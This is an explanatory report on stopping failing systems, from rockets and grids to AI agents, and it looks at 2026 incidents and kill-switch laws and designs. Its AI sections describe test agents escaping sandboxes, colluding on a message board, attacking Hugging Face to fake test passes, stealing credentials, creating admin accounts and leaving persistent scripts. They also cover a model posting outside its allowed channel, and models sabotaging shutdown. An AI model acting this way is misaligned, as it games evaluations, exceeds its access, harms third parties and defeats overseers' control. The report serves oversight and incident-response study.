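Albustami and Taha propose checking in advance whether one disconnection would cause others. For each possible event, their method estimates the voltage at every relay over the next few moments and compares it with the relay's threshold and delay. If the voltage would go too high, the method searches for a fast change in reactive power that would prevent it. In simulations, including one of a 2,000-node grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, the method flagged every event that caused a further disconnection within the relays' time window.

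These results depend on knowing the relays' settings and locations. In Spain, operators had little information about solar installations below 1 MW, and the panel found that some of these also disconnected as the voltage rose. The method can set bounds on missing values or mark a plant as uncertain, but it can't supply the missing data. Nobody has yet shown that it would work in a real control room.

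A stop can spread through overload as well as overvoltage. According to Bialek, power lines disconnected one after another in most earlier large blackouts. When one line disconnects, its power moves to others and may overload them. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes an incident that began when a broken wire disconnected a 400 kV line. Generation in one part of the grid then fell unexpectedly, and within a couple of minutes other lines were becoming overloaded.

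A group of AI agents could fail in this way. Suppose ten sub-agents share 920 requests a minute, and each stops itself if it receives more than 100. If one exits from an unrelated fault, the other nine receive about 102 each and all stop. With 800 requests a minute, the nine would receive about 89 each and continue. One sub-agent can therefore stop safely only if the others have enough spare capacity. The group could also refuse new requests when one member leaves, which would slow the work but protect the remaining sub-agents.

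### Four failure modes and their remedies

The accidents fall into four groups, and some belong to more than one. The disconnections in Spain spread the damage, and the premature ones were also needless.

| Failure | Example | Possible remedy | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stop removes something the system can't do without | Ariane 5 | End only the faulty task, and keep the last working unit on | A damaged unit may send wrong data |
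| The stop is needless | Electron, Kairos | Confirm the problem with another measurement, or widen the limits | A real fault gets more time |
| The stop takes effect too late | Starship | Measure the effect, and test the whole path from trigger to result | Full tests are expensive and may destroy the equipment |
| The stop pushes other parts into stopping | Iberian blackout | Leave wider margins, add short delays and correct the underlying condition automatically | Equipment has to withstand more stress |

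These remedies conflict. A one-second delay on a generator's relay could let a harmless voltage spike pass, but a rocket falling towards a town may travel another kilometre in that time. Ariane 5 would have been safer if less of the system had shut down, while Starship needed a more destructive stop. Before choosing a threshold or a delay, a designer has to know what the rest of the system will do after the stop.

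The accidents also don't show that either people or automatic systems are better at deciding when to stop. Ground officials terminated a sound Electron because their link had failed, and an on-board computer destroyed Kairos because it had been given the wrong limits. On the Iberian grid, people were too slow to help in the final seconds, and the automatic protections acted on local measurements that didn't include their effect on the rest of the grid.

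### What accidents can't reveal about how often stops work

Accident reports are good evidence that a failure is possible and of how it happens, but poor evidence of how often it happens, because inquiries mostly follow losses. When a relay protects a generator and the grid keeps running, there is no major inquiry. The same five accident reports could come from ten automatic stops or ten million, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

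To estimate the rate of missed trips, researchers need to know how often a stop was necessary as well as how often it failed, and for false trips they need the hours of normal operation during which a needless stop could have occurred. Gray's study of Tandem computers was more useful in this respect because it estimated how many hardware faults had occurred, including the great majority that interrupted nothing. The Iberian panel examined one day. Researchers would need records from the many days without a blackout to learn how often overvoltage relays do more good than harm.

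All five accidents also involved a stop that fired. A collection of accidents in which the stop failed to fire might instead lead readers to conclude that designers should set every trigger lower. In Spain, lower triggers would probably have made the blackout more likely.

A single accident can still be strong evidence against a claim of very high reliability. If the termination system on the first Starship had only a one-in-1,000 chance of failing to break up the vehicle promptly, it would have been very unlikely to fail the first time SpaceX needed it. A design weakness is a much more likely explanation, and Musk's remark about the detonation cord supports it.

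The quality of the evidence also varies. Independent experts investigated Ariane 5, but Rocket Lab, SpaceX and Space One each supplied the main account of their own failure. A company may prefer to blame a contractor's setting or a wrong prediction rather than its own engineering. Outside oversight reduces this problem for Electron and Starship but doesn't remove it.

Nobody tried to defeat the protection in these accidents, unlike in the 2017 Triton attack, when intruders tampered with the emergency shutdown controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia.

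## Intrusions and runaway AI agents: what stopped them

Unlike a jammed valve, a breach can spread to new machines while people are still deciding how to respond. Each captured machine may then help capture others, so even a short delay can mean far more machines to cut off.

### How little time a worm leaves

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone's help. On 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer began spreading through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. David Moore and other network researchers reconstructed its growth from recorded traffic. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes, Slammer had reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines, and it infected at least 75,000 in all.

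At that rate, one infected machine becomes about 130 after a minute and well over 10,000 after two. To hold Slammer to 1% of its final reach, defenders would have had to detect it, decide what to do and cut it off everywhere within about 80 seconds. Many network operators started blocking its traffic within about an hour, long after it had finished spreading. The timing condition for stopping a single process also applied to the whole internet in this case, and only an automatic stop could have met it.

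In "Internet Quarantine", from the same year, Moore and colleagues used simulations to estimate how fast an automatic defence would have to react. They modelled Code Red, a slower worm from 2001, and aimed to keep it from infecting more than 1% of vulnerable machines in a day. One defence blocked all traffic from each infected machine and had to act within about 20 minutes of that machine's infection. The other blocked any traffic that matched the worm, whichever machine sent it, and could take about two hours. They calculated both limits assuming that every network took part.

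The second defence had more time because a single filter works against every infected machine, including those nobody has found. Likewise, an operator must find each AI agent to shut it down individually, but a block on a dangerous action applies to all of them.

### Triton: an attack on the shutdown system

In 2017 intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These computers, which are separate from the ones that run the plant, shut it down if a pressure or temperature passes a set limit. The intruders' malware, later named Triton, could change the controllers' programming.

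The plant tripped in June, and the people who examined the controller attributed it to an equipment fault. It tripped again in August, and investigators found the malware. According to FireEye, a security company that worked on the case, the controllers shut the plant down because a comparison between their redundant processors had failed. FireEye judged that the intruders had caused the shutdown by accident.

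The controllers worked as a fail-stop design should. They stopped when they detected an inconsistency in their own state, so they did not have to recognise an attack. The stop left the plant in a safe state and exposed an intrusion that nobody had noticed.

But this happened because the intruders made a mistake. If they had changed every processor consistently, the comparison would have passed. The controllers, like a valve that has jammed open, would then have looked healthy until a real emergency. A low rate of random failures would not have prevented this.

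A stop that runs on software is therefore only as trustworthy as the protections that keep intruders from changing that software. The controllers had a physical key switch that could block changes to their programs, but someone had left it in the position that allowed changes. Such a switch works because nobody can turn it over a network. A mechanical relief valve also resists remote tampering, because it opens under pressure and has no program to change.

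The June trip also shows how an organisation can waste a successful stop. The staff restarted the plant without knowing the true cause, and the intruders kept their access for about two more months.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It ran the models without some of the safeguards used in its commercial products, to measure their full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet and from each other.

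METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared server, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. They got out through unknown flaws in that server, then used credentials that other people had left exposed online. Their main aim was apparently to learn how the test was scored so they could fake a pass.

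METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and they expect it made errors they didn't catch. The broad sequence of events is more reliable than the exact counts, because Hugging Face and OpenAI have each published accounts that agree with it.

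#### Why the agents did not stop themselves

Many of the agents had a task that no model has ever solved. According to OpenAI's August technical report on the incident, there were 198 such tasks out of 898. They made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board. An agent that gave up after a reasonable effort would have had little reason to look for a way out.

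OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, and it rarely gave up. The longer the agents worked, the more likely they were to join the message board. OpenAI also found that the model tried to probe the surrounding systems more often as one of its training runs went on, and that some of those attempts had earned a reward during the run. This resembles the way bacteria lose a kill switch that slows their growth.

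The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but this didn't stop them either. METR looked at 533 agents that were already using the message board when the attack began, and more than 90% quickly joined in.

Some agents ended their own runs, but they did it to help other agents cheat. They volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own task, and several crashed or exited while passing on what they had learned. An operator who saw only the exits could easily have mistaken them for a safety mechanism at work.

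#### Who noticed and who ended it

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected one of them scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this incident among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

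Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use brought down the shared server. The next day responders found that an intruder had gained administrator rights on it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement server. This stopped the agents, but the leaders of the response did not grasp the significance of the messages between agents. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

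The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's live systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July and ran their first command there about eleven and a half hours later. Less than 13 hours after that, they had administrative access to several groups of machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a detection system that uses language models to pick real signals out of security data. Hugging Face closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach's summary of the company's later technical timeline. By then the agents had been inside for about two and a half days and had carried out about 17,600 recorded actions, according to the same timeline, as quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

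The disclosure doesn't include the time of the first alert, so it isn't clear how much of the delay was spent detecting the intrusion and how much was spent deciding what to do. But Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

Its analysts also ran into a different kind of false trip when they asked commercial AI models to examine the attack records. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so the analysts switched to an open-weight model on their own machines.

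None of the three accounts describes an automatic stop triggered by the attack. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent kept running and found another route. A large share of the agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators METR identified, ended at the same moment early on 12 July, but METR doesn't know why. The remaining agents kept stealing credentials that day and copied source code the next.

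Hugging Face had closed its own door without knowing who was behind it, so the tests at OpenAI continued. On 19 July agents in another test broke into more of OpenAI's own systems:

- 12:03 UTC: a monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual account activity.
- 14:43: the agents have stolen access keys and use them to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors.
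- 15:59: they gain full control of a machine outside their sandbox.
- 16:48: an agent creates a new administrator account.
- 17:37: OpenAI's staff begin stopping the tests.

The staff took 5 hours and 34 minutes to act on the alert. Stopping the agents within two hours would have prevented the theft of the secrets. As with Triton, the agents were getting close to the system that was supposed to catch them.

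On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and it blocked all ExploitGym runs. It shut down the known copies of the main model by 23 July, then found and shut down another copy on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

#### Whether a faster stop was possible

The security writer Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asked how the incident differed from the Morris worm of 1988, which was also an experiment that escaped. One difference is how much time people had to act. The Slammer worm doubled in seconds, while the agents took a few hours to gather the first 50 participants on their message board and three days to enter Hugging Face's systems, so a person had many chances to stop them.

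OpenAI has since tightened its rules. Its monitors now read the models' written reasoning, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning sign. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that an urgent alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, the run continued because nobody thought it was necessary to stop it. A pause after an hour would have been far too late against Slammer but early enough to prevent most of the damage at Hugging Face.

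OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the company is judging its own system in hindsight, and an alert two weeks before the breach did not lead to a stop. In August it was still building two further mechanisms. One would end a test automatically if the staff on call did not respond. The other would let staff halt every test of a certain type at once, much like the more effective defence in the worm simulations.

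### A monitor that can pause a session

OpenAI already had an automatic stop of this kind elsewhere. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it was instructed to post its results only on the company's internal chat service. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then posted them on a public website.

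People at OpenAI decided to pause access to the model, and the company then built a monitor that reviews each session as a whole instead of single actions. The monitor can automatically pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work may continue.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be minor. In one miss, the model tried to clear some stuck programs with a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine, but the command timed out. An agent that can stop other processes can therefore cause false trips, in addition to being stopped by them.

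The replay did not always reproduce the original behaviour, so some of the improvement may be due to chance. OpenAI also does not report the rate of false trips. It says only that the first version was deliberately cautious and that the company has since reduced needless interruptions.

An automatic stop can only halt the runs it monitors, and the larger gap was in that coverage. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, several weeks after restoring access to the model with the monitor in place. The Hugging Face attack happened during those weeks. OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning had focused on staff who used them for coding, and much less on research tests.

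### The training run of 20 September

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, Forlini reported in August 2026 (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). A month later, a new incident tested OpenAI's improved controls.

On 20 September an agent in a training run had to identify the author of a blog post by searching a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). An automatic shutdown should then have ended the run, but it failed.

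Staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the missing automatic stop caused confusion about whether the run should have ended. An automatic stop can thus weaken the manual stop that backs it up, because reviewers who expect the system to end any dangerous run may take a run that continues as a sign that it isn't dangerous.

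If the 30-minute rule from August covered this alert, staff took about five times as long as it allowed. A clearer design would show the reviewer whether the automatic stop had triggered and what it had cut off. If the display did not show that the run had stopped, the reviewer would end it without further debate.

The mechanism that failed was a form of self-termination, though headlines such as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) called it a kill switch. The kill switch was the manual stop, which worked, although late.

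The direct harm seems to have been small. But OpenAI had based its safety case on the assumptions that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it, but detection alone did not end the run. OpenAI then chose to pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models until it had checked the repair and attacked its own system to look for more gaps. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* lists two layers of network blocking and a restriction to approved sites among the repairs. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

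OpenAI will not resume training that model, even though the training already penalised this behaviour. A penalty changes a model's behaviour over many runs, but doesn't stop the run in which the breach happens.

### Automatic detection, human decisions

The UK AI Security Institute responded faster when an OpenAI model it was testing used outside accounts and services that the institute had not approved. The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

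| Incident in 2026 | What raised the alarm | Who ended it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests, 27 June | Network monitoring | Nobody, because staff judged a stop unnecessary | – |
| Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | AI-assisted detection | Hugging Face | About 2.5 days from entry |
| OpenAI's tests, 19 July | Account monitoring | OpenAI's staff | 5.5 hours from the alert to the first stops |
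| UK institute's tests, 28 July | Data-transfer monitoring | The institute | About 1 hour from detection |
| OpenAI's training run, 20 September | Monitoring of the run | OpenAI's staff, after the automatic stop failed | About 2.5 hours from acknowledgment |

Software detected the problem in every case, but an automatic stop never ended it. Most of the measured delay came after the alarm, while people decided what to do. This favours a stop that fires by default when nobody responds, but it doesn't show that such a stop would be reliable, since the only automatic stop that should have fired did not. Like the accident reports, these cases can't be used to calculate a success rate.

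Stops of any kind seem to be rare once harm occurs. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and they found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept. When an AI agent could have been stopped but wasn't, it was usually because the technical means to stop it were missing. The 80% figure excludes cases where an early stop prevented the harm.

### What survives the end of a process

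MITRE's *Process Termination*, an entry in a catalogue of defensive methods, explains that most operating systems offer two ways to end a process. The system can ask the process to stop, which lets it save its work and close its files, but a malicious process can ignore the request. The system can also force the process to stop without running any further instructions, though this may leave files or data half changed. Even a forced stop can hang if the process is waiting for a disc that has gone offline, and then someone may have to cut the machine's power.

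Two malicious processes can also keep each other running, because most systems can't stop several processes at exactly the same moment and whichever is left can restart the other. If each checks on the other once a second and an administrator needs three seconds to end both by hand, the first will be running again before the administrator ends the second. MITRE suggests ending the user's whole session or restarting the machine.

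A restart isn't always enough. Slammer existed only in a machine's working memory, so restarting the machine removed it. But other infected machines were still sending out copies, and could reinfect the machine within minutes unless someone had patched the flaw. MITRE notes more generally that ending a malicious process does not stop an intruder who has already set up another way back in.

The agents at OpenAI left several such ways behind, even without intending to return:

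- Credentials: on 19 July, agents built on a different model found key material left over from the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator access.
- Accounts: responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.
- Messages: when a sandbox reset, an agent went back to an earlier state of its memory, but everything it had written on the message board remained for it and others to read.
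- Delayed actions: some agents set up automatic tripwires that sent information to the board after their own runs had ended.
- Programs on other machines: the agents left a script on Hugging Face's servers that kept checking for new commands.

A scheduled job, like the nightly copying job in the online shop, is another kind of delayed action. Automatic restarts can also undo a stop. Many companies use software that replaces any program that stops, so that customers don't notice crashes. That software will bring a compromised agent back within seconds unless someone also sets it to leave the agent off.

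Copies that have spread elsewhere are the hardest to recall. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results that its long-running model had posted publicly, but other people had already seen them, and six later record-setting entries in the same competition cited the post. This did no harm, but a stolen password would have spread in the same way.

Behaviour that an AI model has learned also survives when its running agents are shut down. OpenAI shut down the first message board on 5 July by taking its server offline. Three days later, agents built a new one by a different method. OpenAI had trained their model during the weeks when the first board existed, so the model had probably learned to look for one. Ending every running agent would not have removed that habit. OpenAI eventually locked away the model's stored copies and stopped work on models derived from it.

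For these reasons, responders should isolate the affected machines and revoke the credentials before they end the agents, so that whatever is still running can do less harm. If they end the agents first, any leftover script or stolen key still works while they look for the rest. Once the machines are isolated and the credentials revoked, they can end the processes, remove accounts and scheduled jobs, and rebuild the machines from clean copies. They should save the records they need before erasing anything, because some keys and accounts may be recorded nowhere else.

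Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes testing this in advance with a "stand-down drill". The organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access to its systems and stopped all activity. The drill must include agents that work as a team. In the online shop, the staff could stop all four sub-agents, try every key the sub-agents had held, and watch the databases for a full day to catch any job still set to run overnight.

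## Laws and designs for a switch held outside the system

Few laws require organisations to build a way of stopping their AI agents. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding stop requirement in only seven: the EU AI Act, two laws each in China and South Korea, and one each in Vietnam and California. Several of the enacted laws in the survey had not yet taken effect.

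Most of the seven laws stop a service or a use rather than a running system. In California, for example, an AI provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output, but the system keeps running for everyone else. Only the EU law, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean laws apply to a running system. The table lists them with three American proposals and their status in early October 2026.

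| Text | Status | Who stops the system | What sets off the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Enacted | A person who oversees the system | Not specified |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | In force | Developers, providers or users, at a government agency's request | Imminent harm to life or body |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | In force | Developers and providers, or an agency by order | A serious incident |
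| US, AI Kill Switch Act | In a House subcommittee | The company, on a federal order | An incident as the bill defines it |
| California, S.B. 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | The developer | Conditions the developer sets in advance |
| California, PAUSE Act | Not enacted | The operator of a companion chatbot | A user's second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours |

Nearly all of these texts describe a switch that a person operates. The PAUSE Act comes closest to an automatic stop, because it would have required the operator to keep the chatbot from responding once a preset event occurred. It would also have required a human moderator to review the conversation before the chatbot resumed.

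### What Article 14 requires

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. The person who oversees such a system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The provider must build the stop mechanism, and the company that deploys the system must make sure someone oversees it. That company must also suspend the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

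The Act doesn't define a safe state or specify who may order a halt and on what evidence. Its introductory text mentions built-in limits that the system can't override, which is closer to self-termination, but the article requires only a stop that a person can use. The coding agent in the online shop would probably not count as high-risk, so its maker would not have to provide such a stop.

No public authority may press the button, but national regulators can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, and can give it up to 15 working days to comply. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it, and can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing. These powers suit a product with a lasting defect but are far too slow for an intrusion like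 the one at Hugging Face, where the agents gained administrative access within about a day.

The Korean law has the opposite gap. An agency can demand an emergency shutdown, and the recipient must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the responsible minister can only recommend that developers build the shutdown function.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

No US law written for AI lets the government halt a running system. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give it that power. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. The details below come from the sponsors' draft of 13 July.

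The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to keep the technical means to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

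- The system did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- It sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It concealed a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last three would allow an order before anyone was hurt. But *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a broader power than the draft does, one that covers any system that can cause catastrophic harm. Under the draft, a credible risk is not enough for an order.

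Lawmakers cited the Hugging Face attack in support of the bill, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The bill might not have covered the attack, because its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a test. The government could argue that the exception stopped applying when the agents left the controlled environment, but the draft doesn't settle the point.

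A company that received an order would have to save the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and its operating records, notify users and confirm that it had complied. The government would then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in effect meanwhile. Five days without a reply would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

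The draft requires no automatic stop, so a switch that staff operate by hand would satisfy it. The Secretary also has to consult two other senior officials before issuing an order. This process could work against a model that misbehaves for weeks, but an agent that copies a database in minutes would finish before the order arrived. The draft also sets no conditions for restarting a system after the emergency.

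### What stopped harmful AI in practice

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported cases, to find out what stops AI systems that cause harm. He used 80 incidents to develop his categories and had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently classify the other 1,400. The AI was incidental to the harm in 187 of those, which left 1,213.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these, or 80%. A company that withdrew a product after the harm was complete did not count as having stopped it. The other 241 cases divide as follows:

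| What stopped the system | Cases |
|---|---|
| The company's own decision | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

Only the last row resembles self-termination, and it accounts for 13% of the stops. The database, like accident reports, mostly leaves out stops that prevented harm, so this share doesn't show that automatic stops work less often than outside ones.

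Perez also asked whether a stop would have been possible in the 972 cases without one, and he classed none as impossible. In 340, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was conceivable but something necessary was missing.

Legal authority was missing in 506 of the 632 cases and technology in the other 126. This split depends heavily on one rule, which counts harmful content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. Among systems that act on their own over several steps, 30 gaps were technical and five were legal. But 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so the evidence about AI agents is thin.

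Using language models as coders adds uncertainty. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of cases, but much of that agreement could be chance, because most cases fall into the "no stop" category. The chance-corrected score that Perez reports implies that coders guessing in the same proportions would have agreed about 63% of the time. The models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60% of cases.

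Perez settled disagreements by rules he had fixed beforehand, and decided the disputed cases about agents and physical harm himself. He also checked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed the answer in five, so the models can agree and still be wrong. The 80% figure seems fairly robust, since resolving the disputed cases the other way raises it to about 86%. The split between legal and technical gaps is much less certain.

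### An off-switch built into the chip

None of the laws in the survey covers the processors on which AI models run. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small circuits called security blocks into each new AI chip. They would shut the chip down unless someone outside kept renewing its authorisation. Petrie made shutdown the default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip that is offline and in an unknown place.

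Each block works independently:

1. It generates a random number and sends it to the authoriser, normally through the chip's owner.
2. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old licence.
3. The block checks the signature with a key built into its circuit. This key can verify licences but not create them, so an attacker gains nothing by reading it.
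4. A valid licence adds to the block's usage allowance, and every operation subtracts one from it.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its share of the chip's work, such as directing data from one part to another.

A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them, which Petrie thinks would be extremely hard to do on thousands of chips. He has published only a design, and it would not affect chips already in use.

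The same redundancy makes false trips more likely, because one block that wrongly halts can spoil the whole computation. Suppose each block has a one-in-a-million chance per day of rejecting a valid licence. With 10,000 blocks on each chip, about 1% of chips would fail each day, or 100 in a data centre of 10,000 chips. The blocks would have to be extremely reliable, or the chip would need a way to work around a faulty one.

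Thousands of blocks also give no protection against a common-cause failure such as the theft of the authoriser's key, since every block would accept the forged licences. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to sign each licence and using different keys for different batches of chips. He also suggests including blocks of other designs, some without cryptography, in case someone breaks the main method.

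Losing the network is a problem for honest users too. Petrie proposes issuing licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. But the allowance returns to zero whenever a chip loses power, so a data centre that lost both electricity and its network connection could not restart until a new licence arrived.

Licences that last for days also make this switch slow. Because the allowance is measured in operations instead of hours, a thief could make a licence last longer by running the chip less. The design suits stolen or smuggled chips. It would not have stopped the test sub-agent, because it acts too slowly and the blocks don't examine what the chip is computing.

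### A watchdog on separate hardware

In September 2026, Nvidia announced a faster mechanism called Sentry, which monitors individual agents from a BlueField-4, a processor separate from the one that runs them. In one of Nvidia's server designs, this processor sits on the path between an agent and its AI model, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026). A companion program, OpenShell, runs the agents in isolated environments and enforces rules on their access to files and networks. If an agent tries to cross its software boundary, Sentry can quarantine and stop it.

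Nvidia claims this takes milliseconds (Business Today, *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to keep AI agents within boundaries*). Sentry can inspect an agent's requests and the replies, check the agent's identity and control its access to data and tools. In the online shop, a rule that the test sub-agent may reach only the test database would block the copying at the first request. If the company had allowed all its sub-agents to use both databases, the copying wouldn't break any rule and Sentry might let it continue.

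Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* uses the term "kill switch" loosely. Nvidia's Sentry acts without an outside command, so it is a form of self-termination. The article calls it a safety net rather than a universal off switch, because it enforces limits set in advance and can't prevent every kind of harm.

The separate processor matters most if an agent escapes its sandbox and takes over the machine. Sentry should then keep working because it doesn't depend on that machine's operating system, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*. The title, German for "Nvidia monitors Nvidia", points to a possible common-cause failure, since one company supplies both the computer and its watchdog. Hardwareluxx also considers it an open question whether Sentry can reliably recognise harmful behaviour. Sentry can use other AI models to look for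 unusual activity, but these may share the agent's blind spots.

### Comparing the two kinds of stop

The last column of the table covers permissions that an outsider must keep renewing, as in Petrie's design. The outsider decides whether to renew, and the system stops without a command if the permission lapses.

| | Self-termination | Outside switch | Renewed permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be trusted | The trigger and the part that cuts | The holder's evidence and judgment, and the route to the system | The issuer, its keys and the part that enforces expiry |
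| Speed | Can be milliseconds after the trigger | Often hours or days, because people decide | Up to the full length of the permission |
| Loss of communication | The stop still works | The command may not arrive | The system stops at expiry, even if it is healthy |
| Compromise of the system | The stop fails if the intruder controls the trigger or the cut-off | The stop works if the holder controls something the intruder needs | The stop works if the intruder can't reach the part that enforces expiry |
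| Misuse by the holder | There is no holder, but someone may change the limits or fake the trigger | The holder may stop a healthy system or refuse to stop a dangerous one | The issuer may stop everything by refusing to renew |
| Needless stops | Wrong limits can stop every copy at once | Poor evidence or a broad order can stop far more than necessary | A network or issuer failure can stop healthy systems |
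| Restart | Often automatic, so the fault may return | The holder decides, usually without set conditions | The system needs a new permission |

Self-termination is better when harm spreads faster than people can respond and the trigger is easy to measure, such as access to a forbidden database. An outside switch is better when nobody anticipated the danger or when an intruder controls the machine. A designer can use both, as computer clusters do when they cut power to a node that has stopped responding and should also reset itself. Using both helps only if they don't share a weak point, such as a monitor they both depend on.

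### Objections to an outside switch

An AI agent has no single off switch. Perez lists six points where someone could intervene: the model, the agent's connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. Different companies often control these points. In the online shop, the model's provider could stop answering the test sub-agent, but a copying command already under way might continue. If the shop shut down its own server instead, someone could restart the program elsewhere.

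The usual reply is to stop the agent in several places. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain a working stop at each place and a public emergency power over the underlying infrastructure. That would close many of the gaps, but somebody would still have to coordinate the companies and check that every stop had worked. It would also do little about a model whose weights anyone can download. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats it as an open question how far AI could spread before an international off-switch became infeasible.

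The system may also resist being shut down. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that AI models have been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch. In one set of experiments that Perez describes, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. In a test with more realistic tasks, models resisted shutdown in about 16% of the relevant scenarios. Among the 1,213 real incidents, Perez found only two cases of resistance, one involving a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer.

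These figures measure different things, and reports may miss cases where resistance succeeded. An outside switch can still work on an agent that resists, as long as the agent can't reach the switch, because the agent still needs electricity, a model and valid credentials.

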